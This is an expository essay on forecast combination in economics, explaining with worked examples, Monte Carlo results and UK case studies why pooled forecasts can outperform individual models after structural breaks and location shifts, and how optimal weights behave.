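# Forecast combination as insurance against structural breaks, and whether it applies to AI-driven growth

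## Forecasting models and shifts in the mean

Forecast combination means averaging several forecasts of the same outcome, such as next year's economic growth. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger analysed the idea in 1969, and economists have since found many cases in which the average had smaller errors than the individual forecasts in it. This is a little surprising, because mixing a good forecast with worse ones should make it less accurate. Hendry and Clements (2002) remarked in *Pooling of Forecasts* that nobody seemed to understand fully why it so often does not.

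Their own explanation starts from the fact that economies change, sometimes abruptly. Every forecasting model is wrong somewhere, but different models are wrong in different places, so a change that ruins one model's forecasts may have little effect on another's. A forecaster who cannot tell which change is coming therefore has a reason to use several models, much as a household has a reason to buy fire insurance. Economists developed this argument for forecasts a few months or years ahead. It may also apply to long-run growth if artificial intelligence comes to do much of the work that people do now, because a forecaster could then either extrapolate past growth or try to model what is changing, and the two methods can give very different answers.

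### Terms

The forecast origin is the date at which someone makes a forecast, with only the data available then. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast looks. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average of the squared gaps between outcomes and forecasts, and it splits into two parts:

MSFE = bias² + variance of the errors.

Bias is the average error. A forecast that is one percentage point too low every year has a bias of 1 and no variance, while one that is equally likely to be one point too high or too low has no bias and a variance of 1. Both have a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of 1, although the difference would probably matter to a finance minister. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, accept that forecasts should ideally be judged by the losses their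 errors cause users, but they use squared errors because economists rarely know those losses.

A misspecified model omits or misstates something that drives the outcome, and all economic models are misspecified to some degree. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, and a regime is the period between two breaks. A location shift is a structural break that changes the mean of a variable, such as the growth rate. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, calls the result a "new ordinary", in which outcomes that would have been freakish before the shift become typical. His chart of postwar British growth shows many such shifts, most of them coinciding with major, unexpected changes in economic policy.

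A pool is a weighted average of several forecasts of the same outcome, with weights that sum to one. If two forecasts of 2% and 5% have equal weights, the pool is 3.5%.

Growth forecasts come in two broad kinds. A trend forecast projects past growth forward without modelling its causes. If an economy has grown by 2% a year for decades, the trend forecast for the next decade is about 2% a year. A mechanistic forecast uses a model of what causes growth, such as labour, capital, research and automation. It can differ greatly from past growth when one of those causes changes, and it can be badly wrong if the model misstates how those causes interact.

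### When a pool has nothing to add

Suppose that the economy never changes and that one forecaster has the correct model of it. Call that forecast f. The outcome is f + e, where e is a surprise with mean zero and variance σ² that nothing known at the forecast origin helps to predict, so the forecaster's MSFE is σ². Now give weight w to a rival forecast g, made from the same information. The error of the pool is e + w(f − g). Because the surprise is unrelated to anything either forecaster knew, the MSFE of the pool is

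σ² + w² × (average of (f − g)²).

The second term is never negative. It is zero only if the rival model gets no weight or its forecast always equals f. Otherwise, the pool is worse than the correct model alone.

So if pools do well in practice, some part of this account must be false. Hendry and Clements list the possible explanations. The models may be misspecified, meaning that they use only part of the available information or use it wrongly. The forecasters may have too little data to estimate their models precisely, so that averaging cancels some of the noise. Or the economy may change.

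Misspecification alone can make a pool of forecasts more accurate than either model in it. Suppose growth depends on two unrelated drivers, and each of two models contains only one of them. Omitting a driver adds a to the first model's MSFE and a larger amount, b, to the second's. An equal-weight pool halves each omission, which quarters its squared error, so the pool's extra MSFE is (a + b)/4. This is always less than b, so the pool always beats the worse model. It also beats the better model when b is less than 3a. In a stable economy, however, a single model containing both drivers would be correct and would beat any pool of the two partial models.

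There is another reason to doubt that misspecification alone explains much of what goes wrong in economic forecasting. In a stable economy a misspecified model is inaccurate, but it is no more inaccurate than its record suggests. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show this by writing each driver as a deviation from its own mean:

growth = average growth + β₁ × (driver 1 − its mean) + β₂ × (driver 2 − its mean) + surprise.

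A model without driver 2 leaves out a term that averages zero, so its forecasts are right on average but have a larger variance, which was already visible in its past errors. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* (Hendry, 2005) concludes more generally that incomplete information makes predictions less accurate but leaves them unbiased. Forecast failure, meaning errors much larger than past errors suggested, must therefore have another cause.

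### What a location shift does

If an economy has grown by an average of 2% a year for 40 years and mean growth then rises permanently to 5%, a forecast based on the average of all past growth will adjust slowly because the 40 old years dominate the average. After one year at 5%, the forecast is (40 × 2 + 5)/41, or about 2.07%, and after ten years it is still only 2.6%. After n years at 5%, the forecast is too low by 120/(40 + n) percentage points, so it takes 40 years to halve the initial gap of 3 points.

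A second forecaster predicts that next year's growth will equal this year's. This no-change rule is the simplest robust device, meaning a forecasting rule that adapts quickly after a location shift. One year after the shift, its forecast averages 5%.

The no-change rule forecasts poorly when the mean is stable, though. Suppose that annual growth varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The long average smooths out past variation, so its error is almost entirely next year's deviation from the mean. The no-change rule's error includes this year's deviation as well, which doubles the variance. The table gives the MSFE of both rules at different forecast origins.

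| Forecast origin | Average of all past growth: forecast | MSFE | No-change rule: forecast, on average | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 40 years at 2%, no shift follows | 2.0% | 1.0 | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| After 40 years at 2%, the shift comes next year | 2.0% | 10.0 | 2.0% | 11.0 |
| One year after the shift | 2.07% | 9.6 | 5.0% | 2.0 |
| Ten years after | 2.6% | 6.8 | 5.0% | 2.0 |
| Forty years after | 3.5% | 3.3 | 5.0% | 2.0 |

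With these numbers, the long average takes about 80 years after the shift to regain its lead. It would regain it sooner if the shift were smaller or growth were noisier. If mean growth had moved by only half a percentage point, the long average would have kept the lower MSFE throughout.

The example also makes the no-change rule look better than it would in practice, because the reader knows that a shift has occurred. A forecaster who sees a single year of 5% growth can't tell whether it is the first year of a new regime, a lucky year in the old one, or a mistake in the statistics that a later revision will remove. Castle and colleagues point out that a break looks exactly like a measurement error when there is only one data point since the break, and that the two call for opposite corrections.

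Errors in growth forecasts also accumulate in forecasts of the level of output. After ten years, an economy that grows by 5% a year is about a third larger than one that started at the same size and grew by 2%, so a forecaster who misses a shift from 2% to 5% soon badly underestimates output. On a chart of the level of output, the shift appears as a bend in the trend line. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, recommend adding up growth forecasts to check the levels they imply, because forecasts that look reasonable year by year can be systematically wrong about levels.

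### Models that return to an old equilibrium

Few professional forecasters use a 40-year average. Most standard models respond to recent data, but their forecasts still return to an equilibrium level or growth path. Economists call these equilibrium-correction models. This very large class includes most regressions on time series, autoregressions (which forecast a variable from its own past) and the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models that some central banks use.

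A small version shows the problem. Let growth close half of its distance from the mean each year:

next year's growth = this year's growth − ½ × (this year's growth − mean) + surprise.

If growth moves halfway to its mean each year, a forecaster can know this equation exactly, including the mean of 2%, and still go wrong when the mean rises to 5%. Ignoring random shocks, growth goes from 2% to 3.5%, then 4.25%, then about 4.6%. One-year-ahead forecasts that still use the old mean are 2%, 2.75% and about 3.1% for those three years, each 1.5 points too low. Having the latest growth figure each year does not reduce the error, because the equation still puts the forecast halfway between that figure and the old mean. The error is larger at longer horizons, because the forecast approaches the old mean while growth approaches the new one. Five years ahead, the error is 2.9 points, nearly the whole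 shift.

Clements and Hendry derive this result for general systems of equations. Even if the model was correct before the break, the average one-step error equals the speed of correction times the size of the shift, and it stays the same until the forecaster updates the estimate of the equilibrium. Re-estimating on new data helps, but old data can outweigh new data for a long time, as the 40-year average shows.

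Runs of errors with the same sign are easy to find in real forecasts. Castle and Hendry plot successive forecasts of US output, each running eight quarters ahead, against actual output. After growth slows or turns negative, the forecasts keep pointing upwards, away from the actual series, like the spines of a hedgehog.

Britain's productivity forecasts are a slower and more expensive example. According to Thwaites and Christensen (2025), in *Trend setters*, productivity grew by 2.2% a year in the decade before the financial crisis of 2008 and by 0.5% a year in the decade after it. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), whose forecasts the government uses to test its tax and spending plans, kept forecasting a recovery. In *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, based on data from March 2025, the OBR acknowledges that its successive forecasts were too optimistic. Over ten years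 it cut its assumption about medium-term productivity growth in steps, from about 2.2% to 1¼%. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, attribute the pattern to equilibrium correction, which makes a model keep forecasting a rise back to the old trend after the mean has fallen.

The errors are certainly of the kind that the theory predicts, but it is harder to establish that the equations caused them. The OBR adjusts its model by judgement, and its assumption about trend productivity is itself a judgement, which Thwaites and Christensen describe as roughly halfway between the rates before and after the crisis. A committee that was slow to give up on the old trend would have produced much the same chart without a model. The distinction hardly matters to the user of the forecast, because an outdated mean causes the same errors whether it is in the equations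 or in the forecasters' judgement.

### Why the mean matters more than the other parameters

A structural break can change any of a model's parameters, but Clements and Hendry attribute forecast failure mainly to unanticipated location shifts. They list everything that can make a forecast wrong, including breaks, omitted variables, bad data at the forecast origin, imprecise estimates and chance, and ask whether each source's average effect on the error is zero. Sources with an average effect of zero add to the variance, while the rest add bias, which produces long runs of errors in one direction.

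If growth becomes twice as sensitive to interest rates while average growth and average interest rates stay the same, a model with the old sensitivity will forecast too much growth when rates are above average and too little when they are below. These errors largely cancel over time. Such breaks can be hard to detect even afterwards, and may have no noticeable effect on forecast accuracy. But a central bank that relies on the old model could misjudge what a rise in interest rates will do, so the ranking applies to forecasting only, not to policy.

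A break matters to a forecaster if it moves the mean of the outcome, whichever parameter changed. In the equation growth = 1 + 0.5 × last year's growth, mean growth is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2%. If only the coefficient changes, from 0.5 to 0.8, the mean rises to 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5%. A change in the persistence of growth has therefore caused a location shift of three percentage points. Castle and colleagues make the related point that parameters are unlikely to shift one at a time.

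The derivation shows what kind of break is needed to produce persistent one-sided errors, but how often such breaks happen is an empirical question. The theory deals mainly with abrupt shifts near the forecast origin, and Clements and Hendry acknowledge that it fits gradual drift less well. An adaptive forecaster would have much more warning if the mean rose gradually from 2% to 5% over 30 years.

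### Breaks outside and inside the equation

Whether an event counts as a break depends partly on the model. An extraneous break is a shift in a variable that helps determine the outcome, while the equation for the outcome stays the same. A within-equation break is a change in that equation.

In a simple example, growth depends on investment and energy prices, and one model includes only investment while another includes only energy prices. Energy prices jump to a new level and reduce average growth by two points. This is an extraneous break, since growth responds to both variables just as it did before. The investment model omits energy prices, so its forecasts are now two points too high. The energy model includes them, so its forecasts fall by the right amount once the new price is known. If investment and energy prices used to move together, however, the energy model's estimated effect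 of energy prices will include some of the effect of investment, and its forecasts will also be wrong, by a different amount. Pooling the two forecasts can help because their errors differ.

British unemployment after 2008 fits this description quite well. Castle and colleagues compare two small models estimated on data from 1990 to 2008. One forecasts unemployment from output growth alone, and the other from the gap between the real interest rate and growth. Output fell by about 6%, so the first model forecast a large rise in unemployment, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to about 8%. The second model did far better because it included interest rates, which the Bank of England had cut drastically. The relationship between interest rates and unemployment had held despite the cuts.

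If the equation itself changes, so that the same investment and energy prices bring three points more growth than before, both models miss the extra three points, and so does any weighted average of them. Hendry and Clements note that when a break of this kind comes after the forecasts are made, all the methods fail, usually in the same direction, and averaging neither cures the failure nor makes it worse. Differences appear only later, as some methods adapt while the equilibrium-correcting ones keep missing.

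Hendry and Clements expect extraneous breaks to be far more frequent, because an outcome usually depends on many variables but has only one equation. This is a reasonable presumption for ordinary years. Because the argument rests on counting, however, a forecaster can learn little from it about the size of the breaks or about which kind a particular upheaval will be.

### Before the break and after it

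The second row of the table above covers forecasts made just before the shift. The long average has an MSFE of 10 and the no-change rule an MSFE of 11. The no-change rule does slightly worse because it is noisier, and its quick adaptation does not help because the shift has not happened yet. Its advantage begins only in the following year. Castle and Hendry say that no known method can protect against a shift that happens after the forecast is made. Clements and Hendry remark that devices like the no-change rule do not really forecast, since they only track outcomes closely after the event.

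How much this limits the value of adaptation depends on how often the forecaster can make a new forecast. Someone who forecasts every quarter can start to adjust to a break after one bad quarter. But with a single forecast of growth over the next 20 years, the break may come within that period, and people will have acted on the forecast by the time the data reveal the break.

Clements and Hendry assume throughout that the forecaster knows nothing about the process that causes the break. A forecaster who understood that process could in principle forecast the break itself, but the requirements are hard to meet. Castle and colleagues require that the break be predictable, that information about it exist and be available when the forecast is made, and that the model already use that information. Even then, the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. A mechanistic forecast of growth attempts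 all this, while a trend forecast does not, and the mechanistic forecast's value before a break depends on how far it succeeds.

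## How averaging offsets opposite errors

A forecaster who cannot foresee a break can still combine two forecasts that the break will push in opposite directions. To see how much this helps, let u and v be the errors of the two forecasts, each measured as the outcome minus the forecast, so that a positive error means the forecast was too low. The error of their equal-weight average is (u + v)/2, and multiplying out its square gives

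((u + v)/2)² = (u² + v²)/2 − (u − v)²/4.

The first term on the right is the average of the two squared errors, which is also the expected squared error from choosing between the forecasts by tossing a coin. The second term, which is subtracted, depends only on how far apart the forecasts are, because the outcome cancels out of u − v. The forecaster can therefore calculate it in advance. Forecasts of 2% and 5% are 3 points apart, so the second term is 9/4, or 2.25.

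If growth is 3%, the errors of the 2% and 5% forecasts are 1 and −2 points. Their squares average 2.5, and deducting 2.25 leaves the pool with a squared error of 0.25. The pool's forecast of 3.5% is closer than either of the others. If growth is 6%, both forecasts are too low, by 4 points and 1 point. The squared errors average 8.5, the deduction is still 2.25, and the pool's squared error is 6.25. The pool misses by 2.5 points, which is better than the 2% forecast but much worse than the 5% forecast.

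The pool can never do worse than the worse forecast, because its error is the average of the two forecasts' errors. On a single occasion, it beats the better forecast only if the errors have opposite signs and the larger is less than three times the smaller in size. Errors of 1 and −3 give the pool an error of −1, which ties with the better forecast, and errors of 1 and −4 give it an error of −1.5, which is worse.

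The identity requires no assumptions about the economy, and it also holds on average over many occasions, with MSFEs in place of single squared errors. If the weights are w and 1 − w, the first term becomes a weighted average and the deduction becomes w(1 − w)(u − v)². *Forecast with Forecasts* (Kang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for any number of forecasts, taken from machine-learning research of the 1990s. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide how close to equal the weights should be when combining stock-return forecasts.

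Choosing forecasts because they disagree can make a pool less accurate. Kang and colleagues point out that if two pools have the same average error, the one with more disagreement is more accurate, but adding disagreement usually changes the average error too. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises earlier writers on the wisdom of crowds for overlooking this. In the example with 6% growth, a forecast of zero disagrees more than the 2% forecast because it is further from the truth. Replacing the 2% forecast with zero raises the deduction from 2.25 to 6.25, but the pool's squared error also rises, from 6.25 to 12.25.

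Averaging can reduce forecast errors even without a break. According to Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, if two unbiased and equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of r, the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of their average is (1 + r)/2 times that of either one. If r is 0.8, which is plausible for two forecasters who are surprised by the same events, averaging reduces the MSFE by only a tenth. Averaging can help much more after a break, because the break can give the forecasts large and lasting biases. If those biases have opposite signs, averaging cancels part of them in every period until the models adapt.

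### Two models that each omit a variable

Hendry and Clements observe that nobody sets out to build a biased forecasting model, so if pooling works by offsetting opposite biases, those biases need an explanation. They argue that a location shift creates opposite biases in models that were previously unbiased.

They start with an outcome that depends on two variables. Let the outcome be growth, and let the variables be investment, w, and exports, z, each measured as a deviation from its past mean:

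growth = β₁w + β₂z + e.

The surprise e has variance σ². One forecaster's model includes only investment, and the other's includes only exports. Growth responds to both variables with a lag, so each forecaster already knows the value of w or z that will affect the next period's growth. Then the mean of exports rises by τ. This is an extraneous break because investment, β₁ and β₂ do not change.

The simplest case is one in which investment and exports have always been uncorrelated. Each model then has the right coefficient on the variable it includes, and its error consists of the surprise plus the effect of the variable it omits. Write σw² and σz² for the ordinary variances of investment and exports. After the shift:

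- The investment model misses the whole effect of exports, including the shift, so its MSFE is σ² + β₂²(σz² + τ²).
- The exports model sees the new level of exports and responds correctly. It still misses investment, so its MSFE is σ² + β₁²σw², the same as before.
- The average contains half of each omission, so its MSFE is σ² + ¼[β₁²σw² + β₂²(σz² + τ²)].

As in a stable economy, the average beats both models if neither omission adds more than three times as much to the MSFE as the other. The shift just makes one of the omissions larger. If the units are such that β₁ and β₂ both equal 1, the condition is

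⅓(1 + τ²/σz²) < (σw/σz)² < 3(1 + τ²/σz²).

The middle term is the squared ratio of the two standard deviations. When investment and exports are equally variable, it equals 1, and the condition holds for shifts of up to about 1.4 standard deviations of exports. After a larger shift, the exports model alone is more accurate than the average, because the average includes half of the investment model's bias.

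So the pool forecasts less accurately than one of its members after the largest shifts, which are the ones a forecaster would most want protection from. A forecaster who knew that exports were about to shift should use the exports model, but the next shift may be in investment. Suppose that both standard deviations are 1, that σ² is 0.16, and that exports shift by 2. The exports model then has an MSFE of 1.16, the investment model 5.16 and the average 1.66. If investment later shifts by 2, with exports back at their old mean, the two models' MSFEs are swapped and the average again has 1.66. Over the two episodes each model has an MSFE of 3.16, almost twice that of the average, even though the average was not the best forecast in either episode. Hendry and Clements claim that averaging is superior in this sense, over repeated episodes in which the individual models sometimes forecast well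 and sometimes badly.

They add a similar case, in which a model includes a variable that has no effect on the outcome. When that variable shifts, the model's forecast wrongly shifts too. Averaging that forecast with another includes only part of this error.

A single model with both investment and exports would have an MSFE of 0.16 throughout, still lower than the pool's. Hendry and Clements expect pooling the information to work better than pooling the forecasts whenever the break is extraneous. Their case for averaging is therefore strongest when nobody can build the combined model, perhaps because there are too many candidate variables for the available data or because forecasters do not disclose their methods.

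### When the two variables used to move together

If investment and exports are uncorrelated, the shift biases only one model, and averaging the two forecasts halves the bias. The models have opposite biases if they used to rise and fall together, because the exports model's coefficient then includes some of the effect of investment, which makes it too large.

When exports rise alone, the exports model expects the extra investment that used to come with them, and it forecasts too much growth. The investment model does not respond at all, and it forecasts too little. Let π be the average rise in investment that used to accompany a one-unit rise in exports. The average errors are:

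- β₂τ for the investment model
- −β₁πτ for the exports model
- ½(β₂ − β₁π)τ for the equal-weight pool.

If β₁, β₂ and π are all positive, the two models err in opposite directions. If investment used to fall when exports rose, π is negative and the exports model's coefficient is too small. Both models then respond too little to the shift, so averaging them does not help much.

Hendry and Clements checked these results in a Monte Carlo study, generating artificial data from a known equation and measuring how often and how badly each method went wrong. They set β₁ and β₂ to 1 and the variance of the surprise to 0.16. They ran 50,000 replications per setting, each time estimating both models on a short sample, usually of 20 observations, and forecasting the next one. They varied the correlation between the variables, their standard deviations and the size of the shift. In the selected results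 below, "investment" and "exports" stand for their w and z, and the standard deviation of exports is always 1.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of investment | Shift in exports | MSFE, exports model | MSFE, investment model | MSFE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.52 | 1.64 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 | 6.50 | 4.64 | 0.37 |
| −0.75 | 1.5 | 2 | 6.52 | 4.65 | 5.38 |
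| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.28 | 2.24 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.47 | 5.25 | 1.76 |

In the first three rows, a growing shift makes both models much less accurate but hardly affects their average. By the third row, the exports model is too high by 2.25 on average and the investment model too low by 2.00, so their average is only 0.12 too high. The fourth row has the same shift and almost the same individual MSFEs, but the correlation is negative and both models are too low, by 2.25 and 2.01. The two MSFEs average about 5.6 in both rows, and the identity explains the difference between the rows because its deduction is 5.2 when the biases are opposite but only 0.2 when they have the same sign.

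The last two rows have uncorrelated variables and test the condition derived above. The average beats both models after a shift of one standard deviation, which meets the condition, but the exports model forecasts best after a shift of two, which does not. The result depends on the size of the shift relative to the variable's ordinary variation. When Hendry and Clements made both variables persistent, which increased their variances about fivefold, the average beat both models even after a shift of 2, with an MSFE of 4.05 against 6.90 and 9.10.

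The near-perfect cancellation in the third row is partly due to the chosen numbers. With π at 1.125 and β₂ at 1, β₂ − β₁π is close to zero. If exports instead vary more than investment, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1, π is 0.5 and a shift of two standard deviations leaves the average with a bias of 0.75. The average still has an MSFE of only 0.89, compared with 3.00 for the exports model and 10.23 for the investment model. So averaging still helps when the cancellation is less complete, as long as the correlation is positive.

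When both variables shift, averaging the forecasts can help or hurt. In one experiment with uncorrelated variables, exports rise by 2 and investment falls by 2, so mean growth does not change. The model that includes only exports forecasts too high, and the model that includes only investment forecasts too low. Their MSFEs are 5.19 and 5.53, while the averaged forecast has an MSFE of 0.76. When exports rise by 1 and investment rises by 2, each model captures only part of the increase, so both forecasts are too low. The averaged forecast then has an MSFE of 2.97, worse than the investment model's 2.49.

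Many drivers of growth rise and fall together over the business cycle, so the favourable case is probably common. The simulations cannot establish how common, because Hendry and Clements chose the correlations and the shifts. In the abstract of the version published in 2004, they claim only that averaging can beat the best model when the models are misspecified in different ways, and is likely to do so when there are location shifts.

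### British gas, electricity and water

For real data, Hendry and Clements went back to an example from *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), the article that started this literature. Granger (2001) recalled that the article began with the observation that a simple average of two airline traffic forecasts had outperformed both, which made him and Bates wonder whether a weighted average would do better still. Bates and Granger argued that a rejected forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information, either because it uses different variables or because it assumes a different relationship between the same variables. They warned that in the second case, pooling need not improve on the better forecast.

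Their data on the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries are an example of the latter case. Both forecasts use only past values of an output index. The linear trend assumes that output rises by the same amount each year, and the exponential trend assumes that it rises by the same percentage. For each year from 1950 to 1965, the forecaster fits both trends to all the earlier data and projects them one year ahead. For 1950, the only earlier figures were 58 for 1948 and 62 for 1949. The linear trend added another 4 and gave 66, the exponential trend repeated the percentage rise and gave 66.3, and actual output was 67.

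The table shows the errors in five of the sixteen years and the sum of squared errors over all sixteen. Hendry and Clements calculated the columns for the two trends and for the pool with a weight of 0.16 on the linear trend. The equal-weight column is calculated from their yearly errors.

| Year | Output | Linear trend | Exponential trend | Pool, 0.16 on linear | Pool, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
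| 1955 | 88 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1959 | 103 | −1.3 | −4.8 | −4.3 | −3.1 |
| 1961 | 116 | 3.2 | −1.4 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| 1963 | 133 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| 1965 | 145 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Sum of squared errors, 1950–65 | | 263.3 | 84.4 | 78.8 | about 110 |

Giving a small weight to the much worse forecast reduced the sum of squared errors by about 7%, from 84.4 to 78.8. Clements attributes the gain to opposite errors between 1955 and 1961, when the exponential trend forecast too much output and the linear trend too little. The yearly figures support his dating of the gain, but opposite errors don't fully explain it. The largest gain came in 1959, when both trends were too high and the linear trend was closer. After 1961 the linear trend fell far behind, and including it made the forecasts worse in 1962, 1963 and 1965.

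The weight of 0.16 also depends on hindsight, because nobody could have calculated it without knowing all sixteen errors. Clements calls such a pool infeasible for this reason. Judging by the yearly figures, a combination with any weight between 0 and about 0.3 on the linear trend would have beaten the exponential trend alone. But a forecaster in 1950 had no record to suggest that the weight should be small. Bates and Granger proposed estimating weights from past errors as they accumulate, but this method has its own problems after a break.

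Someone in 1950 with no reason to prefer either trend might well have given them equal weights. The sum of squared errors would then have been about 110, roughly 30% more than with the exponential trend alone. Choosing one trend by tossing a coin would have given an expected sum of about 174, with an even chance of 263. A forecaster who does not know which model is better can expect roughly this from an equal-weight pool, with somewhat more error than the better model and much less than the worse one.

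However, the example is weak evidence about structural breaks. The linear trend failed because it assumed equal yearly increases, which became more and more wrong as output grew by a fairly steady percentage. The process need not have changed. Hendry and Clements treat a wrongly specified trend as nearly equivalent to a location shift, which is reasonable arithmetically because both produce long runs of errors with the same sign. But a forecaster can correct a wrong trend more easily than an unforeseen break. Hendry and Clements found that simple corrections to the exponential forecasts did at least as well as pooling.

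### How much of the gain comes from breaks

Structural breaks have since become a common justification for pooling forecasts, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010) tested this explanation in a paper also called *Forecast Combinations*.

They began with a different kind of break, the within-equation break, in which the equation for the outcome changes. In their model, the outcome follows one driver in some periods and another in the rest, and each of two forecasts tracks only one driver. Suppose the drivers are uncorrelated, the outcome follows each one half of the time, and the forecasts track them without noise. The average then beats both forecasts if each driver's variance is less than three times the other's. If both variances are 1, each forecast has an MSFE of 0.75 and the average has 0.625,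 before adding the variance of the surprise.

The range changes if one driver is active more often than the other. When the first driver is active 80% of the time, the average is more accurate than both individual forecasts only if the second driver's variance is between about 5 and 48 times the first's. A driver that is rarely active must have a large effect when it is active to justify an equal weight.

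This extends the argument for pooling to some changes in the equation itself, but only when one of the forecasts already tracks the driver that takes over and the forecasters have estimated their models on a long history that contains both regimes. A driver that takes over for the first time is a harder case.

Aiolfi and colleagues then asked whether breaks can explain how well pools perform on real data. They fitted models to as many as 43 quarterly US economic series from 1959 to 1999, used the models to simulate data with and without breaks, and compared how pools performed on the simulated and real series. The models without breaks could not reproduce the success of simple pools. Adding breaks brought the simulated results only modestly closer to the real ones. Aiolfi and colleagues describe instability as a partial explanation, and other causes, such as imprecise estimates, presumably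 explain some of the rest.

Their results on real forecasts fit the identity well. For 14 US economic variables at four horizons, they averaged the forecasts of two statistical models with the mean forecast from a survey of professional forecasters. This pool beat the survey mean in only 22 of the 56 cases, but it almost never produced very poor forecasts.

### When neither forecast sees the shift

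All the gains from opposite biases described so far depend on the forecasts responding differently to the shift. In the investment and exports example, exports had already shifted when the forecasters made their forecasts, but growth had not yet responded. If exports shift after the forecasts are made, the exports model's data don't include the shift either, and both forecasts miss the same β₂τ.

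Averaging fails in this case because adding the same amount to both errors leaves the gap between the forecasts, and hence the deduction in the identity, unchanged. Suppose two forecasters expect growth of 2% and 2.5%, and growth jumps to 5%. Their errors are 3 and 2.5 points, and the pool's error is 2.75. The deduction is only 0.06, compared with an average squared error of 7.6.

A shift in something that neither model includes has the same effect, even if it has already happened. Hendry and Clements simulated this by adding a third variable to the equation for the outcome and leaving it out of both models. When its mean rose by 2, both models' forecasts were too low by about 1.9, and so was their average. Averaging reduced the MSFE from 5.35 for the better model to 4.73, because it still cancelled out some unrelated noise. About three-quarters of the remaining MSFE was squared bias, which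 averaging did not reduce.

However, forecasts that fail together may recover at different speeds, and pooling then becomes useful again. The table shows this by returning to the earlier example, in which mean growth rises from 2% to 5%, and adding an equal-weight pool of the 40-year average and the no-change rule.

| Forecast origin | Average of all past growth | No-change rule | Equal-weight pool |
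|---|---|---|---|
| No shift follows | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| The shift comes next year | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| One year after the shift | 9.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The pool is not the best forecast in any row, but it has the lowest MSFE over ten years (eight quiet years, the year of the shift and the year after it), at 2.4 compared with 2.8 for the long average and 2.9 for the no-change rule. Hendry and Clements describe this kind of change in ranking, where the best method before a break does badly after it, as the situation in which averaging can perform best overall. Here the advantage is temporary. If growth stays at the new mean, the no-change rule has the best cumulative record from the sixth year after the shift, because the long average still makes the pool less accurate.

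In the year of the shift, both forecasts are too low by 3 points on average. Any weighted average of them therefore has a squared bias of 9, and no weights between zero and one bring the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) below 10. Hendry and Clements do not expect a pool to improve much on the best forecast when both forecasts err in the same direction.

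## Which weights survive a break

Equal weights are appealing partly because they need no data. A forecaster with a record of past errors can try to do better by giving more weight to forecasts that have usually been accurate. But after a break, that record comes from an economy that worked differently, so it can be a poor guide to which forecasts deserve more weight now.

### The optimal weight for two forecasts

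Bates and Granger worked out which weight minimises the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of a pool of two forecasts. Let V₁ and V₂ be the MSFEs of the two forecasts, and let C be the average product of their errors, which is positive when the forecasts tend to err in the same direction. With weight w on the first forecast, the pool's MSFE is

w²V₁ + (1 − w)²V₂ + 2w(1 − w)C.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal weight, W:

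W = (V₂ − C)/(V₁ + V₂ − 2C).

Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, with MSFEs of 1 and 4. If their errors are uncorrelated, C is 0 and W is 0.8, so the worse forecast gets a weight of 20%. The pool's MSFE is then 0.8, lower than that of either forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, C is 1 and W is 1, so the worse forecast gets no weight. With a correlation of 0.75, W is 1.25 and the worse forecast gets a weight of −25%. A negative weight means the forecaster uses the worse forecast to correct the better one. With these weights, if the better forecast is 2% and the worse one 3%, the pool's forecast is 1.75%.

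Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, gives the formula for any number of forecasts. The formula uses a matrix with the MSFEs on the diagonal and the average products of errors elsewhere. Equal weights are optimal whenever the rows of this matrix have the same sum, which for two forecasts means that they are equally accurate.

Any weight other than W raises the pool's MSFE by

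D × (w − W)²,

where D is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. It follows that the equal-weight pool beats both forecasts exactly when W lies between ¼ and ¾, because ½ is then closer to W than 0 or 1 is. It also follows that an estimated weight beats an equal weight only if the estimate is typically closer to W than ½ is. A forecaster can fail this test because the estimate is noisy or because W has changed since the data came in.

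### Noise in the estimates

In practice, simple averages often outperform sophisticated combinations that estimate their weights from the data. James Stock and Mark Watson called this repeated finding the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Most explanations start with noise in the estimated weights.

Small differences in accuracy can have a large effect on W when two forecasts are alike. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95 and one MSFE is 10% higher than the other, W puts about 97% of the weight on the better forecast. With 40 observations, a difference of 10% can easily arise by chance, so the other forecast might get the 97% in another sample. Forecasts this similar have a small D, which limits the damage but also means there was little to gain from weighting them.

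Elliott calculated that if the forecasts are equally accurate, their errors are not negatively correlated and no optimal weight is negative, the average's MSFE exceeds that of the optimal pool by at most 11% with three forecasts and 25% with four. Estimating the weights of m forecasts from T observations raises the MSFE by roughly (m − 1)/T, and by more if the errors include extreme values or the optimal weights change over time. With three forecasts and only 18 observations, this increase cancels even the maximum gain from optimal weights.

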